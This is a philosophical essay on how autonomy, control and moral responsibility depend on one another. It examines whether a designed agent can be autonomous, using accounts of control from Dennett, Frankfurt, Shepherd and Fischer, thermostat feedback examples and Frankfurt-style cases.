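# Autonomy, control and responsibility: how the concepts depend on one another, and when an account of control begs the question about autonomy

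## The three concepts and the problem they raise together

Autonomy, control and moral responsibility are concepts that philosophers use to describe how agents stand to what they do. To be autonomous is to govern oneself. To control something is, roughly, to steer it. To be morally responsible for something is to be a fitting target of praise, blame or related responses on account of it. Philosophers often explain autonomy as control over oneself, and most of them make some form of control a condition of moral responsibility, so a claim about control usually has consequences for both of the other concepts. A short argument shows the difficulty:

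1. An autonomous agent controls itself.
2. This agent's designer controls it.
3. So this agent is not autonomous.

The agent could be a machine, or a person whom someone raised from infancy to want certain things. Either way, the argument has a gap, because its two premises allow two parties to control the agent at once. It needs the further premise that whatever someone else controls does not control itself. The forum post *autonomy freedom and control* comes close to supplying this premise by definition, dividing control into self-control, which is autonomy, and remote control, which is heteronomy (government by another). Michael Wheeler's *Autonomy*, a handbook chapter on intelligent machines, starts from the similar thought that external causal forces control the behaviour or destiny of anything that lacks autonomy. But it adds that one can sometimes control a self-controlling entity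 without removing its autonomy, by controlling the external factors to which its own mechanisms respond. A host who turns off the heating to make the guests go home controls them in this sense, though each guest decides to leave.

The argument therefore depends on what "controls" means in the second premise. If it means only that the designer's acts are among the causes of the agent's character, then parents and teachers control everyone, and the argument implies that no human is autonomous. If it means that the designer moves the agent as a puppeteer moves a puppet, the conclusion follows, but the premise is false of an agent that deliberates and acts while the designer is elsewhere. The hard case is a designer who chose the agent's motives and then left it to act on them. Philosophers disagree about whether such an agent controls itself, and they disagree in the same way about whether it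 is morally responsible for what it does.

### Kinds of responsibility

John Martin Fischer, in a chapter of O'Connor and Sandis's *A Companion to the Philosophy of Action* (2010), separates causal, role and moral responsibility. Something is causally responsible for an outcome if it is part of the causal chain that leads to it. A lightning bolt can be causally responsible for a fire, and a loud sneezer for waking the baby. Role-responsibility consists of the duties that go with a role, such as a department chair's duty to arrange for certain courses or a parent's duty to get a child to school on time. To be morally responsible, in the sense that concerns philosophers of action, is to be an appropriate target for certain normative responses. A person can be morally responsible for something morally indifferent, and so deserve neither praise nor blame for it.

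A person can be responsible in one of these senses without being responsible in another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes someone who causes an explosion by flipping a switch, with no reason to expect one. She is causally responsible, but it is doubtful that she is to blame. Fischer gives an example of the reverse, in which a person who has a duty to prevent some harm intentionally stands by. He seems morally responsible without having causally contributed to the harm, though Fischer calls the case contentious because one might count the omission as a cause. If a dean forces someone at gunpoint to become department chair, she has the chair's duties but is presumably not blameworthy for neglecting them. Ordinary speech also blurs the distinctions. "She has a moral responsibility to her client" states a duty, while "she is very responsible" praises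 her for meeting her duties. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this second use separately, as responsibility as a virtue.

The designer in the opening argument bears some causal responsibility for whatever the agent later does, and may also have a duty to supervise the agent. Neither would show that the designer is to blame for the agent's acts, or that the agent is blameless.

Being responsible for an act also differs from being held responsible for it. On Fischer's account, an agent is responsible for an act when it belongs to her in a way that would in principle justify certain responses to her. To hold her responsible is to actually direct such a response at her, even if only in silent resentment. Many of these responses are what Peter Strawson called reactive attitudes, such as resentment, gratitude and indignation. *Holding others responsible* distinguishes two senses of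 "holding responsible": regarding someone as a responsible agent at all, and holding her responsible for particular conduct.

Philosophers dispute whether being responsible or being held responsible comes first. On the standard view, people are responsible or not independently of anyone's response, and this fact determines whether it is appropriate to hold them responsible. R. Jay Wallace reversed the order, arguing that an agent is responsible because it is fair to hold her responsible. Fischer objects that fairness is the wrong test. Resenting a goldfish would be a category mistake, but resenting a certain person may make sense and still be unfair to her, and in his view she is responsible all the same. This is an objection to fairness as the link between the two notions, but not to Wallace's more general thought, reported in an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, that it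 is hard to make sense of facts about responsibility wholly separate from the practice of holding people responsible. The dispute matters for control because, on Wallace's view, responsibility requires whatever control makes blame fair, and one cannot identify that control without some moral judgement.

Philosophers also divide moral responsibility itself. Gary Watson's 1996 article "Two Faces of Responsibility" introduced two of the usual labels, and David Shoemaker, in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011), argued for a third:

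- Attributability: the act expresses who the agent is and where she stands on questions of value, as Neil Levy, in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy*, summarises Watson.
- Accountability: others may fairly make demands of the agent and impose sanctions on her if she fails to meet them.
- Answerability: the act reflects the agent's evaluative judgements, so that others can ask for her reasons.

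The meanings of these labels vary from one text to another. In *The Physiognomy of Responsibility* (2011), Fischer and Neal Tognazzini equate the contrast between attributability and accountability with the contrast between being and holding responsible. In the *Companion* chapter, however, Fischer had placed both openness to moral appraisal and openness to the reactive attitudes under being responsible. Two writers who agree that an agent is "responsible" may therefore be ascribing different things to her, and a condition such as control may apply to one of those things but not the other.

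### Four things an agent may control

"Control" has at least four uses in these debates, depending on whether the agent controls an outcome, her own action, her own motives, or another agent.

An assassin fires at her target, and a passing bird deflects the bullet. The example comes from the literature on moral luck, which concerns whether factors outside a person's control can affect how we should judge her morally. The assassin controlled her action, since she aimed and pulled the trigger as she meant to, but she did not control the outcome. Even an assassin who hits her target does not completely control the outcome, because her success depends on no bird getting in the way. If responsibility for an outcome required control over every factor that bears on it, nobody would be responsible for any outcome.

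Control over one's action can also fail while the body moves normally, as it does under hypnosis or an irresistible urge. Control over one's motives is a separate matter. A clerk who serves an insulting customer politely controls what he does but may be unable to stop being angry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) compares a person in the grip of her motives to a political leader who holds office but has no real power. She has the job of deciding how she will act, and she can do that job without really being in control.

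In the first premise of the opening argument, that an autonomous agent "controls itself", the control could be over action or over motives. It could also be self-control in the everyday sense, the capacity to act as one judges best despite contrary motivation. The clerk has that capacity even though he does not control whether he feels angry.

Control over another agent takes many forms, from pulling strings to shaping an education. The same encyclopedia entry describes someone so indoctrinated that she cannot question her own attitudes and is in effect governed by her "programmers". Control over another agent can coexist with that agent's control over herself, because the two may be control over different things. The host with the cold house controlled an outcome, the end of the party, while each guest controlled his own leaving. The opening argument requires that the designer's control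 displace the agent's own, and saying only that the designer "controls" the agent does not establish this.

### Senses of autonomy

Autonomy is easier to grasp in its political sense than in its personal one. When the people of a region claim autonomy, they deny that outsiders have authority over them. An individual who claims autonomy over part of her life makes a similar denial, but her claim may concern either a right or a capacity. In *Autonomy and Responsibility*, Radoilska (2022) takes from Joel Feinberg the idea that a capacity for self-determination comes with a right to it. She illustrates the right with a 1997 British court ruling that a mentally competent patient may refuse treatment "for any reason, rational or irrational, or for no reason at all", even if she will die. The patient must meet a threshold of competence to have this right, but she need not exercise that competence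 well. The opening argument is about the capacity and its exercise, so its conclusion would not by itself settle whether anyone may interfere with the agent.

Autonomy may also be local or global. Local autonomy belongs to a particular act or choice, while global autonomy is a standing condition of a person or a life. Someone who enlists in an army after careful thought makes a locally autonomous choice that begins years in which others decide when he sleeps and where he goes. Conversely, a person who runs her own life may do one thing under hypnosis without losing her global autonomy. Radoilska observes that questions of self-government usually concern longer periods, while questions of accountability usually concern specific actions. Someone who argues from one to the other has to show that both concern the same stretch of conduct. Even if the designer controlled a single act, it does not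 follow that the agent lacks global autonomy.

Personal autonomy, local or global, differs from what Immanuel Kant called autonomy of the will. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant described it as the will's property of being a law to itself. On his view, a will is heteronomous when it takes its principle from an object it happens to desire. He held that a will with the property of autonomy is the same thing as a will under moral laws, which ties autonomy to morality. Most writers on personal autonomy do not make this connection. As the encyclopedia's *Personal Autonomy* notes, a person can govern herself without being able to tell right from wrong, and so, it seems, can autonomously do something wrong without being to blame for it. A Kantian could not describe the case that way. Engineers also use the word in a much thinner, technical sense, calling a machine autonomous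 if it does its task without moment-to-moment direction by an operator. Philosophers have offered several competing theories of what personal autonomy requires, and some require more than self-control.

### Determinism, compatibilism and incompatibilism

Causal determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together make every event inevitable, including human choices. Compatibilists hold that moral responsibility, or the freedom it needs, can exist even if determinism is true, and incompatibilists deny this. Some incompatibilists think people are plainly responsible for some of what they do, and infer that determinism is false. Others, called hard determinists, accept determinism and deny that anyone is morally responsible. Derk Pereboom and others hold that no one deserves blame in the usual sense, whether or not determinism is true.

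The best-known case for incompatibilism is the Consequence Argument, which Peter van Inwagen set out in 1983. If determinism is true, present acts are consequences of the laws of nature and events in the remote past. Those laws and events are not up to anyone now alive, so present acts are not up to anyone either. Compatibilists have traditionally answered that incompatibilists overlook the difference between causation and compulsion. In 1930 Moritz Schlick wrote that a man is unfree when someone locks him up, chains him or forces him at gunpoint. An act can be determined without any such compulsion, and it may be exactly what the agent chose to do. As the Stanford Encyclopedia entry points out, this answer handles imprisonment better than indoctrination, because people whose desires come from brainwashing may also act as they choose. The agent whose designer picked its motives raises the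 same difficulty.

Much of this disagreement depends on what "control" means. In *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom*, Daniel Dennett (2019) holds that free will is an ability to control oneself, that this autonomy is independent of determinism, and that causation and control are different things. In an exchange reprinted in the blog post *Moral Responsibility* (2022), the philosopher Gregg Caruso states that the way people are is ultimately the result of factors beyond their control, and Dennett replies that this is true only of the unfortunate few who could not become autonomous agents in childhood. Caruso is talking about control over the sources of one's character, while Dennett is talking about a normal adult's ability to manage herself. Each man's claim is plausible in his own sense of the word, so neither refutes the other without an argument for the sense that moral responsibility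 requires.

### Begging the question and circular definition

An argument begs the question when it relies on a premise or definition that one has no reason to accept unless one already accepts the conclusion. The conclusion may follow from the premises, but the argument gives anyone who doubts the conclusion no reason to accept it.

The plainest cases restate the conclusion. In Richard Whately's nineteenth-century example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats in its survey of fallacies, someone argues that unbounded freedom of speech must always benefit the state, because it serves the community that everyone may speak without limit. McKeon (2015), in *Inference, Circularity, and Begging the Question*, calls a set of premises propositionally circular when the premises that a reasoner would have to accept in order to accept the conclusion, directly or indirectly, include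 the conclusion itself. Philosophers seldom argue so crudely, and where they do beg the question the fault is harder to see and easier to dispute. The Consequence Argument has itself attracted the charge, which Pendergraft and Fischer (2012) examine in *Does the Consequence Argument Beg the Question?*

A circular definition explains a word by means of the same word, either directly or through a chain of other definitions. For example, someone might define autonomy as self-control, and self-control as the control that autonomous agents have. A person who does not yet understand "autonomy" learns nothing from such a definition, but it differs from a question-begging argument because it need not be offered in support of any conclusion.

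A definition can also beg the question without being circular. Suppose a writer defines control as power over one's conduct that owes nothing to any other agent. The word "autonomy" does not occur in the definition or in anything that explains it. But when the opening argument uses this definition, the fact that an agent has a designer is enough to show that it is not autonomous. A reader who thinks that a designed agent might be autonomous has so far been given no reason to accept the definition. The writer could still defend it with cases that do not involve designers, and if that defence succeeded, the argument would no longer beg the question.

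## What it is to control something

A definition of control is least likely to beg the question about autonomy if it rests on cases in which nobody's autonomy is in dispute, such as missiles, heaters and games of darts. Philosophers have proposed several definitions based on such cases. They agree that causing something is not enough to control it, but disagree about what else is required.

### Causing and controlling

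Dennett distinguishes causing something from controlling it, and supports the distinction with examples of ballistic trajectories and remote control. Someone who fires a rifle causes the bullet's flight but cannot control it once it has left the barrel, so the bullet misses if the target steps aside. Whoever fires a guided missile also causes its flight, but the missile remains under control because its operator or its own guidance system can correct its course as the target moves.

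On Dennett's account, control requires a controller with some aim for the thing it controls, and feedback that gives the controller information about that thing in time to respond. A flood that destroys a village meets neither requirement, since it would have run down the same valley if the village had been somewhere else.

In his 1984 book *Elbow Room*, Dennett says that A controls B when A can put B into whichever of its normal states A wants. The restriction to normal states means that a driver can control a car without being able to make it fly. A must be able to produce the whole normal range, so a passenger who can only pull the handbrake can stop the car but does not control it. Control on this definition is an ability, so a driver who is happy to let the car roll still has control of it. In his 2019 lecture, Dennett adds that each way a thing can vary is an opening for control, which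 a controller may clamp, leave free or actively control. A crane operator can lock the arm, let the load swing or steer the load.

The 1984 definition does not mention feedback, and the two can come apart.

### Feedback in a heated room

Suppose a room's temperature equals the outdoor temperature plus whatever the heater adds. If it is 5 °C outside and the heater adds 15 degrees, the room is at 20 °C. If the outdoor temperature then falls to 0 °C and the heater still adds 15 degrees, the room falls to 15 °C. The heater is a cause of the room's temperature in both cases, but it does not adjust its output to keep the room at 20 °C.

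Now add a thermostat with a target of 20 °C, which sets the heating by this rule:

heating = 15 + 4 × (20 − room temperature)

At 5 °C outside, nothing changes. The room is at its target, so the heating stays at 15. At 0 °C outside, the room temperature T has to satisfy

T = 0 + 15 + 4 × (20 − T)

so 5T = 95, and T = 19. The heating has risen from 15 to 19 degrees, and the room has lost one degree instead of five. A stronger response would lose less. With 9 in place of 4, the room would settle at 19.5 °C. A thermostat of this kind never quite gets back to 20 °C in colder weather, because it adds extra heat only in proportion to the shortfall.

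A different device could do better without any feedback. It could use a sensor on the outside wall to set the heating at 20 minus the outdoor temperature, and the room would stay at exactly 20 °C without anything measuring the room's temperature. But if guests warmed the room by 3 degrees, the device would not respond and the room would rise to 23 °C. On a 5 °C day, the thermostat would let it rise only to 20.6 °C. As long as nothing unforeseen happens, a person with the outdoor device can put the room at whatever temperature she wants, which is all that control requires under the 1984 definition. This suggests that feedback is not part of the meaning of "control". Controllers need feedback because they can rarely predict everything that might disturb the thing they control.

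It is not obvious whether a thermostat or the householder who set it controls the temperature. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) defines being in control as being able to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. The thermostat reliably achieves a goal, but the householder set that goal, so by this definition she is in control and the thermostat is her means of achieving it. The forum writer tsvibt (2022) classifies setting the target of such a device as delegation, in which one party controls an outcome by making it the target of another's control. On this account, the householder controls which temperature the room stays near, while the thermostat controls how much heat the room gets from hour to hour.

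Suppose the householder moves out and leaves the dial at 20. Her choice still explains why the room is at 20 °C and not 18 °C, but she can no longer change the temperature, so by Dennett's definition she no longer controls it. Dennett's defence of autonomy under determinism relies on a similar point about the past.

### Frankfurt on guidance

In "The Problem of Action" (1978), Harry Frankfurt asked what makes a bodily movement something that a person does, as opposed to something that happens to her. Di Nucci explains in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* (2013) that what matters for Frankfurt is whether the movement is under the person's guidance while it is going on. Frankfurt rejected the usual answer, which Donald Davidson had developed in 1963, that a movement is an action because of what caused it. On that view, flipping a switch is an action because the agent's desire for light and her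 belief that flipping the switch would provide it caused her to move.

Frankfurt starts from purposive movement. A movement is purposive when some mechanism would correct its course if other forces interfered, and when whatever explains the interference does not also explain the correction. If a gust of wind pushes a cyclist to the left, the wind explains the swerve, but her balancing explains why she straightens up. Not every purposive movement is an action. Carter, discussing Frankfurt, gives the example of pupils that dilate when the light fades. A mechanism in the eye, rather than the person, guides that movement.

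Guidance need not involve any actual correction. Frankfurt describes a car that coasts downhill under gravity while its driver, satisfied with its speed and direction, never intervenes. The car is still moving under his guidance, because he is prepared to intervene if necessary and in a position to do so more or less effectively. If he had fallen asleep, the car might have followed the same path with nobody guiding it. The thermostat is in a similar state when the weather stays at 5 °C. It does not adjust the heating, but it would if the room cooled.

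Di Nucci thinks this passive kind of control, being ready to intervene, saves the account from circularity. If we explain action as controlled movement, and control as something the agent does, we have explained action in terms of action. Being ready to intervene is not an action, so it can help explain what action is. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza use the name "guidance control" for a condition on moral responsibility that requires more than readiness to correct a movement.

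### Shepherd on repeatable success

In *The Contours of Control*, Shepherd complains that philosophers rarely discuss control itself and tend to describe some special kind of control while discussing another topic. His account begins with the idea that an agent in control could do the same thing again, even if circumstances were somewhat different. On this account, an agent's degree of control over carrying out an intention is her success rate across a large and well-selected set of possible circumstances in which she has that intention and tries to carry it out.

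The rate depends on what counts as success. In Shepherd's example, Bill aims at a dartboard's bullseye in 100 such circumstances. He hits it 11 times, lands within an inch of it 46 times, and lands within five inches 82 times. His degree of control is therefore 0.11 for hitting the bullseye but 0.82 for getting within five inches.

How much control someone has also depends on which circumstances one includes. Shepherd calls control "hot" when the circumstances include motives that tend to get in the way, such as fear or a craving, and "cold" when they do not. Nic makes 91 per cent of his basketball free throws but has begun to miss the ones that decide games, so he has less hot control than cold. He wants to score but lacks the ability to calm his nerves, which is close to self-control in the everyday sense. Shepherd also distinguishes narrow control, for which the surroundings stay constant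 and only the agent's own condition varies, from wide control, for which the surroundings vary too. An amateur darts player who throws well only in his own pub with his own darts has little wide control.

Shepherd's account therefore depends heavily on what "well-selected" means. Roughly, he says a set is well-selected if it gives an interesting measure of the agent's control. As a definition, this would be circular, because he explains control in terms of well-selected sets. He adds two constraints that don't involve control. The set must be large enough to give robust statistics, and it must fix the agent's causal powers in some principled way, so that attempts made in good health are not mixed with attempts made with a broken arm. But a writer could still raise or lower an agent's control by choosing different circumstances to count. If he then draws a conclusion about her autonomy from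 her degree of control, he has to defend that choice independently.

Shepherd distinguishes having control from exercising it on a given occasion. To exercise control, an agent must behave in a way that matches her plan to some degree and falls within her normal range, and the behaviour must come about through the causal pathways that normally produce her successes. Shepherd also holds that differences due to noise don't affect how much control an agent exercises. Suppose a player who makes half his free throws makes one and narrowly misses the next, and nothing relevant differs in how he produced them. He exercised no more control in the first than in the second.

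### Luck, deviant chains and a beetle

Frankie is a hopeless batter who has never hit a home run. He tells himself to believe, shuts his eyes, swings hard, and hits one. His intention caused the home run, and the result was exactly what he intended. Shepherd nevertheless denies that the home run was an exercise of control, because Frankie would hardly ever hit one if the ball came an inch higher or a mile per hour faster. On Frankfurt's account, it was not an exercise of control either, because Frankie could not adjust his swing to the ball with his eyes shut.

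The two accounts disagree about skilled throws. Once a dart has left Bill's hand, he can't correct its path. On Frankfurt's account, Bill guides only the movement of his arm, but on Shepherd's he has considerable control over whether the dart lands near the bullseye. If control required feedback up to the last moment, a markswoman who hits her target 99 times out of 100, in all sorts of wind, would not control whether she hits it. That requirement seems too strict. She controls the outcome by what she does before she fires, even though she does not control the bullet in flight.

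In a deviant causal chain, an intention leads to the intended result by a route that makes the result an accident. In an example Shepherd borrows from Alfred Mele, a philosopher intends to knock over a glass to distract a commentator, and the intention upsets him so much that his hand shakes uncontrollably and knocks the glass over. Frankfurt can exclude this case because the philosopher was unable to steady or steer his hand. Shepherd excludes it because a hand shaking uncontrollably would seldom knock over the intended glass. In a case Davidson discussed, a man shoots at his enemy and misses widely, but the noise frightens a herd of wild pigs, which trample the enemy to death. The gunman guided his arm and finger well, so guidance of bodily movement does not explain what went wrong. Shepherd's account does, because a shot that misses widely rarely causes animals to trample the target to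 death.

A deviant chain that somebody makes reliable is harder for Shepherd to handle. Suppose an assistant hides under the table and pushes the glass into the path of the philosopher's hand whenever it begins to shake. The shaking now brings about the intended result nearly every time, and it is also the normal route to that result. The philosopher seems to meet Shepherd's conditions for control over the glass, though he cannot steady his hand and knows nothing about the assistant. Shepherd could reply that a well-selected set of circumstances would include some without the assistant. But he thinks it plausible to count relevant tools as part of an agent's constitution, so he would need a reason to treat the assistant differently from a familiar set of darts.

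Di Nucci and Shepherd use deviant chains for opposite purposes. Di Nucci argues that philosophers should give up causal theories of action, because the cases trouble us where the agent lacks control, and the mental states that caused the movement do not fully account for control. He concedes that an intuition about control does not prove that a theory of action must include control as a separate condition. Shepherd keeps the causal theory and tries to give it the account of control it lacks. He first considers defining the exercise of control as behaviour that an intention causes non-deviantly, but sees that this would be circular if "non-deviantly" meant "in a controlled way". He avoids this by defining non-deviance statistically, by the pathways that normally lead to success.

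The statistical definition leaves out where an intention came from, which Shepherd says is outside the scope of his account. By this definition, two people who carry out the same intention with the same success rate have the same degree of control, even if one formed the intention after years of reflection and the other had it implanted by someone else.

An animal can show whether an account of control relies too heavily on human planning. *Agency as Internal Control* (2024) describes a dung beetle leaving a pile of dung to escape competition from other beetles. It gets away wherever it starts, even if obstacles briefly force it back towards the pile. Its movement is purposive in Frankfurt's sense, and its success is repeatable across varied circumstances. But Shepherd's account applies only to behaviour that serves a motivational state, such as an intention or a desire, that represents some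 event or state of affairs. The beetle's repeated escapes do not settle whether it has such a state.

### Wants and agents

The beetle and the thermostat both raise the question of whether a controller must have wants. Dennett's 1984 definition requires them, but he seems to understand such terms broadly. In *Nijmegen Lectures October 2018*, Dennett (2018) attributes a simple form of self-control to bacteria, oak trees and ants, which requires sensitivity to the surroundings but nothing like consciousness. If an oak has wants in the sense the definition requires, it is hard to see why a thermostat could not. Shepherd is stricter and requires a representing state. Di Nucci, following Frankfurt, holds that control does not require psychological states as causes.

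There is good reason to require at least a target, because without one nothing distinguishes success from failure. We could not say, for example, whether a thermostat that kept a room at 19 °C was working. The target can be as simple as a number on a dial. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* goes further and allows that a controller's goals may be merely attributed to it. Whether the controller must also want the target, in the psychological sense, is partly a decision about how to use the word "control". Someone who defines control as requiring wants, and then argues that a machine controls nothing because it has none, has shown only what follows from that definition.

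The accounts also differ over whether a controller must be an agent. Shepherd holds that nothing can be an agent unless it can control something, and he defines control as something that agents have. Both claims could be true, but they can't together explain what agents and control are, because each concept is explained in terms of the other. Frankfurt's account has a related gap. He distinguishes movements that the agent guides from movements guided by a mechanism that one cannot identify with the agent. This correctly classes the dilation of a person's pupils as a movement she does not guide, but it does not explain why the mechanism in her eye is not the agent while the one that steers her arm is.

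*Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) places control in a mental state. My intention to raise my arm controls the movement if I would not have raised it without the intention, and if I would also have raised it in other similar circumstances given the same intention. States of this kind are "control variables" for the action, and highly specific states of the brain are too fine-grained to play that role. Without the restriction to mental states, a test of this sort would not pick out controllers. In the room with fixed heating, every change of one degree outside changes the room by one degree, and yet the weather has no target for the room and controls nothing in Dennett's sense. With the thermostat, the relation becomes

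room temperature = 3 + 0.2 × outdoor temperature + 0.8 × target

so the dial now makes four times as much difference as the weather. Even so, the dial is like a steering wheel. Its position makes a difference to the outcome, but someone else has to turn it.

### Shared control and chains of control

The argument that a designed agent cannot be autonomous depended on the premise that a thing does not control itself if someone else controls it. Whether that premise is true is one case of a more general question about whether two parties can control the same thing at the same time.

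Two people cannot both be able to set the same quantity to any value they want, whatever the other does. If Ann and Ben both had such control over a room's temperature, and Ann wanted 20 °C while Ben wanted 16 °C, the room would have to be at both temperatures. They can share weaker control. Each may be able to set the temperature as long as the other leaves it alone, and to shift it a little against the other's resistance. tsvibt imagines a thermostat turned up to 90 °F in a room where an air conditioner is running. The air conditioner fails to keep the room cool, but it makes the furnace work harder. In the room described earlier, on a 5 °C day, an air conditioner strong enough to remove 4 degrees would lower the temperature only to 19.2 °C, because the heating would add 18.2 degrees instead of 15.

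A driving instructor with her own set of pedals shares control with the learner. As long as she is satisfied with his driving she does nothing, but she is ready and able to intervene, which is what Frankfurt required of the driver coasting downhill. The car is therefore under the guidance of both. Frankfurt used another example to deny that responsibility requires the ability to do otherwise. In it, a standby intervener would make an agent act in a certain way if she wavered, but never has to. Di Nucci argues elsewhere that this example is incompatible with Frankfurt's account of guidance. Whether or not Di Nucci is right, the intervener resembles the instructor. If readiness to intervene is enough for guidance, the agent's movement may be under the intervener's guidance as well as her own.

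*Group agents, moral competence and duty-bearers* distinguishes positive from negative control over a person's goals. Positive control is her general ability to form, update and act on her goals in light of her moral understanding. She has negative control only if nobody else can interfere arbitrarily and decisively with those goals. If a hidden overseer could rewrite her goals at will but never does, she lacks negative control, though she may have positive control.

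The premise about designed agents is therefore true if and only if "control" means, for both the designer and the agent, control that holds whatever the other does, and both control the same thing.

*Physical limits of inference* (2007), a mathematical study of devices that make inferences, defines control so that no device can control itself. A device controls a quantity only if it can force the quantity to have or lack any given value while also correctly answering whether it has that value. No device can do this to its own output, because if the question is whether its output is "no", both "yes" and "no" are false answers. The definition also rules out two distinct devices controlling each other. But it has little bearing on people, since a person can keep her temper without being able to answer every question about her own answers.

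Control can also run through an intermediary, as when A controls B and B controls C. tsvibt's example is a general who gives orders to a commander, who gives orders to privates. The general controls the privates because he controls how the commander controls them. By contrast, a program that speeds up a piece of code without changing what the code does has not controlled the code's effects on anything else, except how quickly they come.

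Control often passes down a chain only in some respects. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, a delivery company decides what its truck driver delivers, but the driver decides how to drive the truck and unload the packages. Through him, the company controls where a parcel ends up, but not which lane it travels in. Similarly, someone herding sheep with a dog can move the whole herd without controlling each sheep all the time.

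On Dennett's definition, A can control C through B if A can put B into any of B's normal states and, for each state of C, B has a normal state in which it puts C there. A must also know which state of B to aim for. If A controls only some features of B, A's control extends to C only when C depends on those features. An employer who controls a decorator's hours but not her choice of paint does not control the colour of the wall.

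On Shepherd's account, control can also weaken along the chain. If the general gets the commander to give the intended order nine times in ten, and the commander gets the privates to carry it out nine times in ten, then the general succeeds about 81 times in 100, assuming the failures are independent. With five such links, he would succeed about 59 times in 100. He could use feedback to do better, by asking for reports and repeating orders that weren't carried out.

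A human intermediary can also refuse, so tsvibt does not count a request to a free person as the kind of control one has by setting a thermostat. The success rate alone may not reveal the difference, because a friend who likes to help may comply as often as a soldier who fears punishment. The difference appears only when they would rather not comply, since the friend will then often say no and the soldier will mostly obey. Someone who could shape what the friend wanted could be as sure of her as an officer is of his soldiers, without using threats, because she would seldom want to refuse.

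## The control that moral responsibility requires

A thermostat can control the temperature of a room, but it makes no sense to blame it when the room is cold. So moral responsibility must require a more demanding kind of control, or something besides control. Fischer thinks it requires both. He includes a condition about knowledge because a person who flips a switch may have perfect control of her hand, yet not be responsible for the explosion that follows if she had no reason to expect it.

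Philosophers call the link between responsibility and control the control principle. *Responsibility beyond Control* (van de Poel and Sand 2023) compares two versions of it. In Dana Nelkin's version, people are open to moral assessment only to the extent that what they are assessed for depends on factors under their control. Van de Poel and Sand prefer the version that people are blameworthy only for things within their control. They find Nelkin's too broad because some moral assessments depend little on control or not at all. For example, one can think a man cold without supposing that he controls his temperament.

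Both versions leave open what kind of control they require. A traditional answer is the Principle of Alternative Possibilities, which says that a person is morally responsible for an action only if she had the power to do otherwise. This explains why we excuse someone who misses a meeting because the lift got stuck. It also gives the Consequence Argument much of its importance, because if determinism removes the power to do otherwise, and responsibility requires that power, then nobody in a deterministic world is responsible for anything.

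### Control without alternatives

Fischer distinguishes regulative control, which includes the power to do otherwise, from guidance control, which an agent shows in how he actually produces his behaviour. Fischer (2010), in *Precis of My Way*, explains the difference with two cars. The first driver signals, turns the wheel and steers carefully to the right, though he could have steered left, so he has both kinds of control. The second driver does the same things and his car responds normally, but its steering has a fault that he doesn't know about. If he had tried to go in any other direction, the car would have veered right along exactly the path it in fact took. He steers the car to the right just as the first driver does, rather than by sneezing or having a seizure, so he has guidance control. He lacks regulative control because he could not have made the car go anywhere else. In the terms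 of Fischer's *The Value of Moral Responsibility* (1999), he controls what happens without having control over it.

Similarly, if the instructor in a dual-control car would override any attempt to turn left, a learner who turns right guides the car without being able to make it go left.

These drivers still have some alternatives. Each could have decided to turn left, or tried to, and perhaps that is why they are responsible for turning right. The same goes for the man in John Locke's example, who chooses to stay in a room without knowing that the door is locked. In the cases Frankfurt introduced in 1969, a standby intervener would prevent the agent from even deciding otherwise. *Responsibility and Self-Expression* (Fischer 1999) sets one of these cases in a voting booth, where Jones is choosing between Gore and Bush. Without his knowledge, a neurosurgeon named Black has put a device in his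 brain. If the device detects the brain pattern that precedes a choice of Bush, it will stimulate Jones's brain so that he chooses Gore and votes for him. Jones deliberates and chooses Gore for his own reasons, so the device only monitors him.

Jones could not have chosen or voted otherwise, yet he seems as responsible for his vote as any other voter. Fischer concludes that responsibility requires guidance control but not regulative control. Whiteley (1992) points out in *The Requirement of Alternative Possibilities for Moral Responsibility* that the example does not show that someone can be responsible without any control. Jones seems responsible because his own deliberation produced the vote. Black's readiness to intervene may be enough for guidance in Frankfurt's sense, but only Jones had guidance control of the vote.

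### Objections to Frankfurt cases

The main objection is a dilemma about the early brain pattern. If the pattern and the laws of nature together guarantee the choice that follows, an incompatibilist will not agree that Jones is responsible, because the two sides dispute whether anyone can be responsible under such conditions. If the pattern instead leaves his choice open, Jones could have shown the pattern that usually precedes a vote for Gore and still have chosen Bush, so he had an alternative. Carl Ginet and David Widerker raised objections of this kind in the 1990s.

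Defenders have answered both halves of the dilemma. Alfred Mele and David Robb, and later Derk Pereboom, devised more elaborate examples meant to leave the agent no alternatives. On the deterministic half, Fischer infers from the example only that if determinism rules out responsibility, it does not do so by removing alternatives. This leaves open whether responsibility is compatible with determinism. Frankfurt himself replied, as the Stanford Encyclopedia's *Moral Responsibility* reports, that making an action unavoidable differs from bringing it about, since Jones's reasons bring about the vote for Gore even though Black's device makes it unavoidable.

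This reply is more persuasive about Black than about determinism. Removing the device from the story would not change how Jones came to vote. If determinism is true, however, the causes that made his choice inevitable also produced it. An incompatibilist can agree that an idle device makes no difference and still deny that Jones is responsible. She may say that determinism had removed his alternatives before Black arrived, or that it deprives him of ultimate control, which would extend to the sources of his character and motives. The voting booth example does not refute the second view, which Fischer takes seriously and argues against separately.

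Another objection is that the device leaves Jones a small alternative, since his brain could have shown a different pattern. Fischer calls such alternatives "flickers of freedom" and concedes that every case with a prior sign contains one, but he thinks they are too slight to matter. Suppose for the sake of argument that Jones is not responsible because he has no alternatives. Now add the possibility that his brain involuntarily shows a different pattern, after which the device makes him vote for Gore. It is hard to see how this could make him responsible for the vote he actually casts, and Fischer compares the idea to alchemy.

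Michael McKenna, Keith Wyma and Michael Otsuka have looked for a more substantial alternative. They argue that Jones could have avoided responsibility altogether, because if the device had acted, the vote would not have been his own doing. Wyma compares his first bicycle ride without training wheels, when his father ran beside him, ready to catch him. He could not have fallen, but he could have faltered, and he thinks the triumph was his because he did not. Fischer replies that Jones would have escaped responsibility only by accident, without choosing to. Wyma's reading of the bicycle ride also seems doubtful, because a child so steady that he could not have faltered would deserve just as much credit for keeping the bicycle upright himself.

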